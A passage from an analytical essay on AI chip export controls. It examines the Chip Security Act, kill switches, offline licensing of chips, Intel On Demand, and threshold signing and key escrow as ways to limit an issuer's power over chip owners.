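A company could therefore comply without adding anything to a chip.

| Subject | May 2025 text | June 2026 text |
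|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Location verification within 180 days | Checks for illegal diversion within one year |
| Suspected diversion | Licence holders must report it | Commerce may require reports |
| Workload checks | Commerce must study them | Not mentioned |
| Changes to a chip's function | Commerce must study them | Not mentioned in the study |
| Further mechanisms | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them |
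| Kill switch or geofencing | Not mentioned | The Act does not direct Commerce to require either |
| Record of each chip's location and user | Commerce may keep one | Commerce may keep one |

The reporting rule became optional, but it could also cover more cases. The 2025 text required a report only when there was credible information that something was wrong. Under the June text, Commerce could ask for a report whenever a mechanism still fails, after a reasonable time for repairs, to confirm that a chip has not gone to a forbidden place. An honest owner might then be reported because of a persistently slow network connection.

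The study of further mechanisms also remained, in a looser form. Commerce would have to complete it within two years and repeat it annually for three more. It would cover ways to prevent tampering, along with "any other method the Secretary determines appropriate" to prevent unauthorised use. That wording is broad enough that workload checks and changes to chip function could return. Under the June text, however, the Secretary must prioritise reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks when choosing mechanisms. The Secretary could also add any country to the destinations of concern, which would matter to a company like the one in Kuala Lumpur, whose country came under export controls after the company had bought its chips.

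### The bill's status in December 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. The full House passed its defence bill on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. That bill apparently lacked Huizenga's amendment, since Kasanmascheff writes in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that it had nothing comparable to the chip restrictions under discussion in the Senate. By November the Senate's version of the defence bill contained the Chip Security Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*.

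On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include the Act in the final defence package. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that the leaders of both chambers had already agreed. The package still had to pass Congress, but it had done so every year for half a century, so the Act was likely to become law. President Trump had not spoken in favour of it by late November.

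Negotiators had also not released the final wording when Eastland wrote. Her sources said the bill had changed minimally, without specifying from which earlier version. She describes a requirement for location tracking or inventory monitoring, which fits the choice of methods in the June text. It is less clear whether the reporting duty stayed the same, because a Reuters article in The Standard says chipmakers would have to notify the government of suspected diversion, while the June text only allows Commerce to require this. The clause on kill switches could also have changed.

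### Not required, forbidden and impossible

Under the June text, nothing in the Act "may be construed to direct the Secretary to" require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's capability or functionality. The text gives two examples, a kill switch and geofencing, which stops or limits a chip outside a permitted area. This clause is a rule of construction, which tells officials and courts how to read the rest of a law. It means the Act doesn't oblige the Secretary to require a kill switch. The clause doesn't prevent Nvidia from building one, whether for commercial reasons or to please a government.

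The clause may not even prevent the Secretary from requiring a kill switch. The Act elsewhere says that the Secretary "may" require enhanced mechanisms, and a clause saying that the Secretary need not require a kill switch does not clearly forbid it. A court could read the clause more strictly, on the ground that Congress obviously had kill switches in mind. But the Act leaves Commerce's other export-control powers intact. Commerce decides which advanced chips may leave the country, so it could perhaps make a shutdown function a condition of an export licence without relying on the Act.

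Supporters have described the clause as stronger than it is. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the wording it quotes says only that the Act may not be construed as requiring them. FDD Action (2026), which urged members of Congress to vote for the March version, says that version's rule of construction ensures that required mechanisms do not affect how chips function. That claim does not cover a function that Nvidia adds by choice.

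A real prohibition could take two forms. Congress could forbid agencies from demanding a shutdown function, which would still let vendors add one voluntarily. Or it could forbid vendors from selling chips that have one and penalize violations. The second would protect owners better, although a later Congress could repeal it and a vendor could secretly violate it.

Neither kind of law changes the chip. If a chip has no remote shutdown mechanism, a vendor that later wanted one would have to replace the hardware.

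| Statement | What someone would need to add shutdown | What the owner might notice |
|---|---|---|
| The law does not require shutdown | The vendor's decision | Perhaps only another firmware update |
| The law forbids vendors to add shutdown | A new law, or a vendor willing to break the old one | A public vote, or very little if the vendor acts secretly |
| The chip cannot be shut down | New silicon | That the chip needs replacing |

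Nvidia says its chips have no kill switches and pledges that they never will. If that is true of the current chips, no shutdown command exists today. The pledge about future chips is company policy, however, and Nvidia broke no law when it withdrew its earlier assurance that Fleet Intelligence would be optional.

### How a firmware update could add shutdown

A chip doesn't need a special shutdown circuit for its vendor to disable it. The vendor could add the function after the sale in four steps:

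1. It writes firmware that refuses new work, or runs the chip extremely slowly, when a certain condition arises.
2. It signs the firmware, so the chip accepts the code as genuine.
3. The owner installs the release, perhaps because it also repairs a security flaw or because newer software will not run without it.
4. The condition arises. It could be a command that the server passes to the chip, a failed location check, or simply a date.

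The firmware can do this because it already manages the chip's power and clock speed, which it lowers when the chip overheats. It also prepares the memory and other circuits when the chip starts up, so a firmware release that skipped one of those steps could make the chip unusable.

The same reasoning limits an assurance from one supporter, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, that software for delay-based location checks could not disable a chip or alter its performance. A vendor could write software with that limit, but the group also says the vendor could deliver it as an update, with no change to the hardware. The vendor could deliver a later update without that limit in the same way.

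Designers could make a later addition impossible by building the chip so that it cannot accept new firmware. They could store the firmware in permanent memory, or the factory could burn a fuse that closes the update route before sale. Buyers would then only have to worry about what the original firmware contained. But the vendor could never repair a flaw discovered later, which is a serious drawback for a chip that may handle valuable data for years. Nvidia rightly counts timely repairs as part of responsible computing.

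The designers could instead keep updates but remove the firmware's ability to stop the chip. Fixed circuits would have to start the chip, keep it above a minimum speed, protect it from overheating and pass it work, regardless of the firmware's instructions. This much larger redesign would have to cover every part of the chip that the work depends on. If the firmware still controlled access to memory, for example, it could stop the chip by cutting off its data.

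Without either change, an owner can refuse updates. This protects a chip already in use as long as the owner can tolerate its unpatched flaws and other software still supports the old version. It does not help someone buying a new chip, which comes with whatever firmware the vendor chose.

### The arguments over the Act

Supporters see the Act as a way to sell more chips abroad. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that without verification, the United States must either restrict exports to whole regions or accept smuggling, which it estimates at 140,000 chips in 2024. Senator Tom Cotton's office likewise quotes him as saying that stronger security would let the country keep expanding access to its technology. The June text partly supports this argument, because under it Commerce would recommend where export rules could be loosened for chips with security mechanisms. Foundation for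 American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* adds that chipmakers could choose the verification method, possibly including inspections, so the bill would not lock them into one technology.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is less persuasive on privacy when it says that location data would stay with companies unless they had a problem to report. But both the 2025 and 2026 texts let Commerce keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip and require companies to supply the information. Commerce could therefore learn about chips that nobody suspects of having moved, although the Act does not require a live feed to the government.

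Critics had good reason to object to the original study clause. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law argued that it would in effect lead American manufacturers to install a kill switch. It cited proposals for operating licences, published by CNAS and the research organisation RAND in January 2024, as evidence that officials might choose one. This overstated the risk, since the bill ordered a study first and the Secretary could have rejected the idea. But a Secretary who found the idea appropriate would have had to require it. The June text removes that duty and the explicit reference to changing a chip's function, which answers much of the objection.

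The Center's other security concern is that manufacturers sell the same chips at home and abroad, so an attacker who found a flaw in an export mechanism might use it against American government or military systems. The June text applies no requirements to chips inside the United States, but the concern remains because a vendor that used one firmware release worldwide would put the same code on those chips.

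The danger to hospitals is smaller under the June text, which exempts chips not designed or marketed for data centres. A scanner with its own processor would normally fall outside the Act, although a hospital that relied on a cloud service could still lose that service if someone disabled the provider's chips. The Center also warns that buyers could turn to Chinese suppliers. Commerce could waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and foreign chips had become a sufficient alternative, but by then some customers would already have left.

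A location check is a modest requirement, and most of the remaining risk comes from the powers that accompany it. Congress could remove much of that risk by stating that no agency may require a shutdown function and by replacing "any other method" with a closed list of methods. Commerce would then have to go back to Congress before requiring anything broader.

### Foster's plan for operating licences

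Representative Bill Foster, one of the Act's cosponsors, wanted a wider measure from the beginning. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) describes the plan he announced ten days before Huizenga introduced the House bill. Foster wanted to track exported chips and prevent them from starting up without a proper licence under export controls. He acknowledged that the startup restriction would be harder to build, but thought enough was known to begin detailed discussions with chipmakers.

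He told Reuters that smuggling was already happening on a large scale. He feared that the Chinese Communist Party or the Chinese military would use large numbers of chips to design weapons or to develop artificial general intelligence, which he considered as immediate a concern as nuclear technology. The 2025 bill required only the tracking and left changes to a chip's function to the study.

Foster now plans to propose the second part in 2027. According to Infobae's account of his interview with MIT Technology Review, advanced chips would need an operating licence, and each would have to verify it before connecting. ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?* links the plan to a weakness of location checks, which reveal smuggling only after it has happened and cannot disconnect the chip. This weakness is serious for someone whose main concern is what the Chinese military might compute.

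Foster's plan is good evidence that a narrow measure can lead to a wider one, but not that its purpose drifted, because he has sought both parts since May 2025 and both are meant to stop smuggling. However, the wider measure would give whoever issues the licences a power over lawful owners that a location check does not. The Act's clause on kill switches could not prevent this, because it governs only how to read the Act, and a later law can still require the wider measure.

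This is still one representative's plan, and Congress may never pass it. Foster's party, the Democrats, takes control of the House in January 2027, which may improve the plan's chances. The Act could also make licences easier to introduce, especially if companies comply through delay checks. Their chips would then already identify themselves to a server at intervals, and a licensing system could use the same keys and connections. Site audits would put much less of that system in place.

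## Expiring licences in place of remote shutdown

Under an expiring licence, a chip stops working when its signed permission runs out, without anyone sending it a command. CNAS and RAND proposed this in January 2024 as "offline licensing", and Foster's planned bill would make something similar compulsory. Expiring licences avoid some of the dangers of a kill switch, but whoever issues them can still stop every chip by refusing to issue new ones.

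### A licence measured in clock cycles

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) sets out a minimal version of offline licensing that a vendor could add to existing chips through a firmware update. Each licence is a small file containing the ID of one chip, a licence number and the number of clock cycles the chip may run. A regulator signs it with a private key. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in just under a week. He chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely follow the time a chip is in use.

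The chip stores its own ID, the regulator's public key, the highest licence number it has used and a meter of the cycles it has left. It then works through these steps:

1. When it starts up, it looks in its memory for an unused licence. The owner may have stored several.
2. It checks that the licence is for this chip, has a higher number than any it has used before, allows a sensible number of cycles and has a valid signature.
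3. If the licence passes, the chip records the number as used, adds the cycles to its meter and begins work.
4. The meter counts down. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.
5. If it finds none, it sends an error message asking for more and refuses all work.

To get more licences, the owner sends the regulator a list of chip IDs through a website or by email. Before signing the licences, the regulator can ask who the owner is, where the chips are and what they are used for.

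The licence number prevents an owner from using a licence twice only if the owner cannot alter the chip's record. Ordinary flash memory is not safe enough, because the owner could copy its contents before using a licence and restore them afterwards. Petrie prefers the one-way fuses that already provide rollback protection, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare, so each licence would have to last longer. With 60 spare fuses and one fuse per licence, a chip with a five-year life could receive one licence a month.

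In Petrie's alternative, the chip generates a random number each time it starts, and the regulator signs a permission for that number only. This needs no record of past licences, but the regulator has to respond to every restart and so learns when each one happens.

Nvidia's public documents suggest that the H100 has the security features this design needs, although they do not show how much secure memory is free. Someone with the right equipment could still tamper with the circuits. The design also lets the vendor change whose licences the chip accepts, because the regulator's public key is part of the firmware. The vendor's signature stops an owner from replacing that key, but the vendor could sign a new release with a different one.

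### Thousands of locks on one chip

In September 2025 Petrie proposed a stronger version in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. The design spreads thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip. Each block controls a simple but essential part of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or directing data from one place to another. The block generates a random number, and the owner passes it to the issuer, which signs a licence valid for that number alone. If the signature is valid, the block adds to its allowance of operations. Each operation uses some of the allowance, and when none is left the block stops the part of the chip's work that it controls.

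An attacker has to break only one mechanism to defeat the firmware version, but would have to disable most of the security blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. The main threat Petrie considers is a secret project with a budget of about $1 billion that aims to unlock more than 10,000 chips. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up roughly 0.5 per cent of a chip like the H100.

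The issuer's public key is also part of the circuit, so the vendor cannot change the issuer with a firmware update. This protects the owner from the vendor later taking over licensing, unless the issuer hands over its private key or lets the vendor decide which licences it signs.

Restarting the chip matters more in this design, because every security block's allowance returns to zero when the power goes off, and each block must then generate a new random number and wait for the issuer to sign it. The firmware version also loses the rest of its current licence, but it can start again with another from its memory.

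Both designs are still proposals. Neither paper reports a prototype, and no public one appears to exist. Petrie estimated in 2024 that a firmware prototype would take about three months and a more robust version six. The security blocks would have to be built into new chips.

### What licences avoid

Petrie chose an expiring licence because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a smuggled chip. Its location may be unknown, and its owner can shield it and keep it off the internet. A licence still works in those conditions because the chip stops if no renewal arrives.

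The lack of an "off" signal also addresses part of Nvidia's argument that an attacker could turn a kill switch against every chip at once. An attacker who stole the licensing key could only sign more licences. That would ruin enforcement, because some chips would keep running when they should have stopped, but it would not shut down anyone's data centre.

An attacker could still stop honest owners' chips by preventing the issuer from supplying licences. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* concludes that destroying every copy of the private key would permanently disable the chips. Cutting the issuer's communications would disable them until the connection was restored. Petrie recommends keeping backups of the key in several places, making licences last for days, and planning to deliver them by satellite or on a storage device. Most chips would therefore keep working through a short attack,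 whereas a kill switch could stop them immediately.

Licences also suit data centres that keep their chips off the internet for security, because staff can carry requests out and licences in by hand. This is easier with the firmware version, where the owner only has to send a list of IDs. With security blocks, the owner has to send about 10 kilobytes of random numbers, and Petrie acknowledges that the owner of an isolated data centre may worry about leaks, since a random number is hard to tell from an encrypted secret.

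For a lawful owner, the main advantage of expiring licences is time to respond. A shutdown command can take effect before the owner knows about it, but if the issuer refuses to renew a licence, the chip still works until the current one expires. The owner can use that time to complain, go to court or rent other chips.

### Shutdown by refusal to renew

An expiring licence is less dangerous than a shutdown command because chips keep working until it expires. But this delay does not support the claim that licences are not a kill switch, since the issuer can still switch chips off without sending a command, by not renewing their licences. Petrie himself calls the security blocks an "off-switch".

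Suppose the company in Kuala Lumpur has 100,000 chips with 90-day licences, and the expiry dates are spread evenly over those 90 days. The US government then restricts exports to Malaysia, and the issuer stops renewing. Until every chip has stopped, the number that have done so is:

chips stopped = number of chips × days since refusal ÷ length of licence in days

About 1,111 chips stop each day as their licences expire. A third have stopped after 30 days, and all of them, about 100,000, have stopped within 90. A different licence length would change these figures considerably.

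| Length of licence | Chips that stop each day | Stopped after 30 days | All stopped within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 100,000 | 100,000 | 1 day |
| 7 days | 14,286 | 100,000 | 7 days |
| 90 days | 1,111 | 33,333 | 90 days |
| 1 year | 274 | 8,219 | 1 year |
| 5 years | 55 | 1,644 | 5 years |

If five years is also the chip's useful life, and each licence begins when the chip enters service, the company would have retired the chips in the last row anyway. The issuer then has almost no power to misuse, but it also has almost no way to enforce anything, because a smuggler who obtained a chip soon after its activation could use it until it was obsolete.

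Shorter licences give the issuer more power over smugglers and lawful owners alike. If the issuer refuses to renew 90-day licences, the chips run for another 45 days on average. In that time, 100,000 Nvidia A100s could in theory perform another 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, more than the 10²⁶ threshold in the old US executive order. With weekly licences, they could perform about 9 × 10²⁴ on average before the licences expired. A government worried about a dangerous training run would therefore want licences that last days, but a lawful owner would then have only days to object to a refusal.

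The 90-day figure is also optimistic for the owner, because it holds only if no chip restarts. If each chip had security blocks and a power cut hit the whole site on day ten, every remaining chip would need a new licence immediately. Even without a power cut, the company's customers might leave as soon as they heard about the refusal, long before most of the chips stopped.

A refusal to renew a licence may be harder to challenge than a shutdown command. A signed command is evidence that someone with the key decided to stop the chip, but an issuer that wants to avoid a dispute can leave a renewal application "under review" until the licences run out. The owner might not be able to prove that the delay was deliberate. A court would have to make the issuer sign new licences, which a Malaysian court, for example, could not easily do to an American agency. Chips that need licences would also stop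 if the issuer went bankrupt or its staff made a mistake, whereas chips with a kill switch would keep running until someone used it.

Regulators can adopt a new reason for refusing a licence without changing the chip. Petrie's 2024 paper suggests that they could refuse a licence if an inspector finds chips missing, or delay licences more broadly if a frontier AI system shows very dangerous capabilities. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes offline licensing among the tools for a worldwide pause on AI training above a set amount of computation, which expert panels would revise regularly. These proposals state their purposes openly, so they are not evidence that anyone has misused a licensing system. But they show how easily a system built to stop smuggled chips could also stop chips whose owners have broken no rule.

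### Ways to limit refusal

If the issuer supplies licences in advance, the owner has a reserve. With four unused 90-day licences for each chip, the Kuala Lumpur company could keep using its chips for most of a year after the last delivery. The reserve mainly makes licences less useful for new sanctions, because a government that changed its rules would have to wait for the reserve to run out. The issuer would also learn less about the chips, since the owner would contact it less often.

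However, a smuggler with the same reserve could also use the chips freely for most of a year. Petrie treats stockpiling as an attack for this reason, and suggests that regulators demand signed proof that a chip has used its old licences before they grant more. The main security-block design prevents stockpiling, because a block has to generate its random number before the issuer can sign a licence for it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* also describes a version that uses a counter instead of random numbers. With a counter, an issuer that wanted the owner to have a reserve could probably predict the next few values and sign licences for them in advance.

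Another remedy is to require the issuer to renew a licence unless a stated condition fails. The condition might be that an inspector can find each chip at its declared site. This would limit the use of renewals to impose new sanctions or commercial pressure, because a change in foreign policy or a dispute over the price of another product would not be grounds for refusal. But the chip cannot enforce this rule by itself. If it kept running until it received a notice that the condition had failed, the notice would be a shutdown command, and a smuggler could block it.

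Automatic renewal therefore has to happen outside the chip. An independent escrow agent could hold a year's worth of signed licences and release one every 90 days unless the condition failed. The issuer could not stop the chips early without the agent's help. The agent would still need evidence of whether the condition had failed. If that evidence included frequent location reports or usage records, a rule meant to prevent sanctions would increase surveillance.

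The chip could also slow down when its licence expired, which would make a refusal less damaging. Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, tested ways to do this in a simulation of an Nvidia A100. They wanted to restrain AI models whose intentions nobody can verify, and they object to a full shutdown because it also stops harmless work and creates a single point of failure. The most effective changes were to the L2 cache, a fast memory that the whole chip shares. Cutting its capacity to an eighth reduced the speed of prompt processing by up to 80 per cent but hardly affected the speed of text generation. Making the cache respond eight times more slowly mostly slowed text generation instead.

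If an expired licence cut performance by 80 per cent, the Kuala Lumpur company would still have the equivalent of 20,000 chips. It could keep its most important services running, so sanctions would do less harm. A smuggler would also keep a fifth of the computing power. Ma and colleagues simulated chips running trained models, so their results don't show how much the same changes would slow training, the effect that matters most for a limit on training. They also haven't built the circuits in silicon.

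Slowing a chip is a milder sanction than shutting it off, but it could make it easier for vendors to reuse the control commercially. A vendor with only an on-off control can charge for access to the chip, but one that can adjust the speed of different tasks can sell each of them separately. It might charge a basic price for generating text and a higher one for processing long documents at full speed.

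Commercial reuse is easier to limit with conditions fixed at the time of sale. The purchase contract could list every ground for refusing to renew a licence and rule out new fees, and the buyer could sue if the vendor later demanded one. The contract could also apply the export rules in force on the day of sale, but a government could override that term, just as Singapore's police powers overrode the promise that TraceTogether data would be used only for contact tracing. A law exempting chips already sold from new sanctions would give stronger protection, at least until the legislature changed it.

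How licences reach the owner also affects the vendor's power. Petrie thinks chip companies should probably not decide who gets a licence, because they might approve bad customers to avoid the poor publicity of refusing them. He suggests that the regulator could sign the licences and the chip companies could distribute them from their existing servers. But a vendor could then hold back a signed licence until the owner paid a disputed bill, so the owner should be able to collect it directly from the regulator. That would not weaken security, because the signature reveals any alteration and each licence works on only one chip.

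### Intel On Demand

CNAS compares its operating licences with the product keys that unlock paid software, and notes that some companies already use hardware licences commercially. Intel sold them for server processors under the name Intel On Demand. According to TechSpot, Intel first presented the idea in 2021 as Software Defined Silicon. Some of its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors contained accelerators (circuits for particular jobs such as encryption and moving data) that stayed off until the customer paid.

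Intel let customers pay according to use or buy a one-time activation, either when they bought the processor or later. According to Lenovo, which sold servers with these processors, a customer who placed an order received a code by email and entered it on a website, along with the server's serial number and the processor's inventory number. The website then generated an activation key for the customer to install.

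Inside the processor, activation worked much like offline licensing. According to the Linux kernel documentation (2022), software first wrote a key certificate into the processor's permanent memory, then the licence. The hardware used the certificate to check that the licence was genuine, changed the processor's configuration, and activated the feature after a full restart. According to technical documents from Intel (2022), each licence had its own ID and specified the processor it was for. The processor also metered how much the customer used each feature, and could sign its licence and meter records so that an outsider could check them.

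| Part of the system | Petrie's 2024 design | Intel On Demand |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | A regulator | Intel, with server companies |
| Chip the licence is for | Chip ID | Processor inventory number |
| Check on the licence | Regulator's public key in the firmware | Key certificate in permanent memory |
| Meter | Counts down to zero and stops the chip | Records use of each feature |
| Without a licence | The chip does no work | The extra features stay off |

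Chip licensing works in much the same way whether a regulator uses it to catch smugglers or a company uses it to sell upgrades. Each design has a signed file for one chip, a check that the file is genuine and a circuit that stays off without the file. Intel On Demand, which sold upgrades, gave the issuer less power, however. The processor's ordinary functions needed no licence, and Intel's published licence format has no named field for an expiry date or an allowance, so a customer who had paid once did not need Intel's permission again every few months.

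Buyers had mixed reactions at first. ServeTheHome's review of the processors, *4th Gen Intel Xeon Scalable Sapphire Rapids Leaps Forward*, called the idea "intriguing" and expected some customers to like paying only for what they used. But Intel had not cut the price of the basic processors in return, and the reviewer thought the aim was to get more money from each customer. Readers were harsher. One compared the scheme to a BMW with heated seats that the driver must pay to switch on, and another worried that Intel might not renew a subscription. A neocloud would face the same danger under offline licensing, although Intel's scheme involved no government.

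Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reports the wider criticism that customers had to pay again for circuits already inside a processor they had bought. Intel had tried something similar around 2010, when it sold a code that unlocked extra memory and processing features on one desktop chip. According to TechRadar, reviewers and enthusiasts attacked that scheme too, and Intel soon dropped it.

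Intel appears to have abandoned On Demand. Tom's Hardware reports that Intel archived the public repository for the On Demand software in November 2025 and has removed most of the documents from its website. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* adds that the newer Xeon 6 processors do not have the feature. However, a support page that Intel last reviewed in February 2026 still describes On Demand features for fifth-generation processors.

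Intel's experience suggests that customers can sometimes defeat commercial reuse by refusing to pay, but it is uncertain how much their objections influenced Intel. They could also turn to Intel's rival AMD, and ServeTheHome expected some of them to consider it. A neocloud waiting for scarce Nvidia chips is in a weaker position. If export law required a licence for every advanced American chip, switching to another American supplier would not help.

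## Splitting the signing key among several parties

A regulator that signs chip licences alone can stop every chip that needs one, and a vendor that signs firmware alone can change what its chips do. Threshold signing removes that sole control by giving several parties a share each of the private key, so that they can produce a valid signature only if enough of them take part. The protection this gives depends on how many parties must agree and whether anyone can pressure several of them at once.

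### How parties sign with a key nobody holds

In a threshold scheme, n parties hold shares of the signing key, and any t of them can sign. Adi Shamir published the underlying idea, secret sharing, in 1979. When t is two, the shares are points on a straight line. Suppose the private key is the number 7, and the line starts at height 7 and rises by 3 at every step. Its heights at steps 1, 2 and 3 are then 10, 13 and 16, and three parties receive one of these points each. Any two of them can draw the line and follow it back to 7. One party alone learns nothing about the key, because a line through a single point can start at any height. A higher threshold uses a curve that takes more points to determine.

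If two parties pooled their points to work out the key, whoever did the sum would then hold all of it. In threshold signing, each party instead applies its own share to the message and hands over only the result. Take a toy signature that multiplies the key by a number representing the message. If that number is 5, the correct signature is 7 × 5 = 35. The party at step 1 calculates 10 × 5 = 50, and the party at step 3 calculates 16 × 5 = 80. Following a line back from those two steps to its start means taking one and a half times the first value and subtracting half of the second:

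1.5 × 50 − 0.5 × 80 = 35

The signature is correct, and nobody had to calculate the 7. In this example, anyone could still find it by dividing 35 by 5, so real schemes replace multiplication with an operation that nobody knows how to reverse in a practical amount of time.

Whoever drew the line also knew the key. To avoid this, each party can draw its own secret line and give every other party one point on it. Each party then adds up the points it received and one from its own line. The totals lie on a new line, which starts at the sum of all the secret starting heights. That sum is the key, and no party ever knows it.

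A chip can check a threshold signature against a single public key, as it would an ordinary signature. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes an alternative in which the chip stores every party's public key and counts valid signatures from different parties until it has enough. This needs slightly more memory and code, but it leaves a record of who signed. Many threshold schemes don't, so a party that approved something improper could deny it.

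### The numbers needed to act and to block

If a signature requires t of n parties, any t of them can produce one, and any n − t + 1 can block it by refusing. In a 4-of-5 quorum, any four parties can sign and any two can block a signature.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that someone manages to press any given holder into misuse, regardless of what happens to the other four. A wrongful shutdown command needs at least four holders:

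5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00046, or about 0.05 per cent

With one holder, the chance would be 10 per cent, so the quorum makes a wrongful command more than 200 times less likely. But if the chips run on expiring licences, nobody has to send a command. Two holders who refuse to sign renewals are enough to stop the chips:

1 − 0.9⁵ − 5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴ = 0.081, or about 8.1 per cent

A quorum that protects chips well against unwanted commands also exposes them to key holders refusing to sign, and against refusals it is hardly better than trusting a single issuer. Lowering the threshold reduces the risk from refusals but increases the risk from commands, and raising it does the reverse.

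| Signatures needed | Chance of a wrongful signature | Refusals that block | Chance of a wrongful block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 5 | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 4 | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 3 | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 2 | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 1 | 41% |

A wrongful signature on a licence gives a smuggler permission to run chips. A designer who thought this as bad as stopping an honest owner would choose 3 of 5. A designer more worried about stopping honest owners might choose 2 of 5 for licence renewals and keep 4 of 5 for new firmware, using a separate key for each.

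The table covers only deliberate misuse. A holder who loses a share, goes bankrupt or is slow to answer has the same effect as one who refuses. Under a 4-of-5 rule, if two holders lost their shares and had no backups, nobody could renew a licence again.

### Independence of the holders

All these figures assume that pressure on one holder doesn't affect the others. If one government can compel all five, and there is a 10 per cent chance that it does, the chances of a wrongful command and of a wrongful refusal are both 10 per cent. Adding another ten holders under the same government would change neither figure.

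Even partial overlap among the holders raises the risk of misuse. Suppose two of the five are in the same country, whose government has a 10 per cent chance of compelling both together, while the other three are independent. The chance of a wrongful command rises from 0.05 to 0.28 per cent, which is still low. The chance of a wrongful refusal rises to 12.5 per cent, because that government now controls the two refusals needed to block a signature. For an owner who relies on renewals, this quorum is worse than a single issuer. Three fully independent holders, any two of whom could sign, would serve that owner much better, with a 2.8 per cent chance of each kind of misuse.

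Holders of the key shares in five countries could still depend on the same evidence. If they all refuse a renewal whenever a location server reports a chip in a forbidden place, the server's operator could stop the chips in Kuala Lumpur by adding Malaysia to its list of forbidden places, without pressing any holder to act improperly.

The key holders could also depend on the same software. The company's 100,000 chips, with 90-day licences, would need about 1,111 renewals a day, and the holders are unlikely to review each one by hand. If all five automated their approvals with one supplier's program, a flaw or hidden instruction in it could affect them all. Separate software would help, as would requiring each holder to obtain its own evidence before refusing a renewal.

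### The Clipper chip's two escrow agents

The US government tried to reassure the public with a split key in 1993, when it introduced the Clipper chip for encrypting telephone calls. Each chip had its own secret key. The government divided the key into two parts, each useless alone, and gave one part to each of two escrow agents. Investigators with legal authority for a wiretap would request both parts and combine them to decrypt the calls. This was a 2-of-2 quorum, so either agent could block decryption.

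The Clipper chip's designers split each phone's decryption key, rather than a signing key, and investigators reassembled it. They could then decrypt any call from that phone, so the government needed rules about when they had to stop using the key. A threshold signature grants less power because it approves one message without reassembling the key.

When the White House announced the chip in April 1993, it said that "two independent entities" would run the two key banks. In February 1994 Attorney General Janet Reno identified them as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, and the Treasury Department's Automated Systems Division. Both belonged to the executive branch, as did the FBI, which was likely to be among the main users of the keys.

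Civil-liberties groups objected that a president who wanted to misuse the escrow system would have authority over both agents. If each agent independently had a 10 per cent chance of giving up its part of the key, the chance of losing both parts would be 1 per cent. With one authority over both agents, that chance would rise back to 10 per cent. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, suggested in 1994 that separation of powers in the escrow system might make the public more willing to accept it. A court or a private body could have held one part, for example.

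The Justice Department's rules for releasing keys did little to answer the objection. A breach of the rules would not in itself give a defendant grounds to have wiretap evidence excluded, so outsiders had little means of enforcing them. In July 1994, Vice President Al Gore wrote to Representative Maria Cantwell accepting that a future system should allow private escrow agents.

Hardly anyone used the Clipper chip, so its history can't show how the two key holders would have behaved under pressure. It is better evidence of how people judge a split key. They cared less about the number of holders than about who could give them orders. A chip buyer in Malaysia would likewise see little difference between a key split between two US agencies and a key held by one.

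### The shared ceremonies for the internet's root key

The internet's domain name system translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. The root zone is the file at the top of this system, and it lists .com, .ru and every other ending, with the servers responsible for each. ICANN, a non-profit organisation in California, coordinates the root zone. Since 2010, digital signatures have allowed computers to check that root zone data is genuine, and those signatures all depend on one private key.

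ICANN keeps copies of the key in tamper-resistant devices at two sites, in California and Virginia. About four times a year, staff and volunteers meet at one of them for a signing ceremony, which ICANN broadcasts online. Each site has seven volunteers from the internet's technical community, drawn from various countries. They hold the keys to deposit boxes containing the smart cards that activate the device, and at least three of them must take part. Another seven volunteers hold parts of the secret that protects the backups, and a recovery requires five of them.

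Each device holds the whole private key and the quorum only controls access to it, so this isn't threshold signing in the strict sense. The volunteers at a site could block signing only if five of the seven refused to take part. ICANN's staff could also block a ceremony, since they control the building and the safes.

The root zone's signatures expire, so missing key holders endanger it as they would a licensing system. Each ceremony normally produces enough signatures for about three months. In April 2020, when the pandemic prevented most volunteers from travelling, some of them sent their deposit-box keys to ICANN, and a small group of staff produced enough signatures for nine months. This kept the system running, but for that ceremony ICANN's staff had physical control of those keys, which the volunteers normally keep from them.

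In a ceremony, the volunteers also authorise only the working keys that Verisign, an American company, uses to sign the root zone, not individual entries. ICANN and Verisign could therefore process the removal of .ru without asking the volunteers to sign anything. Similarly, if chip firmware took its list of permitted places from a server, the quorum that signs the firmware would not have to approve changes to the list.

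### ICANN's refusal and RIPE NCC's sanctions duties

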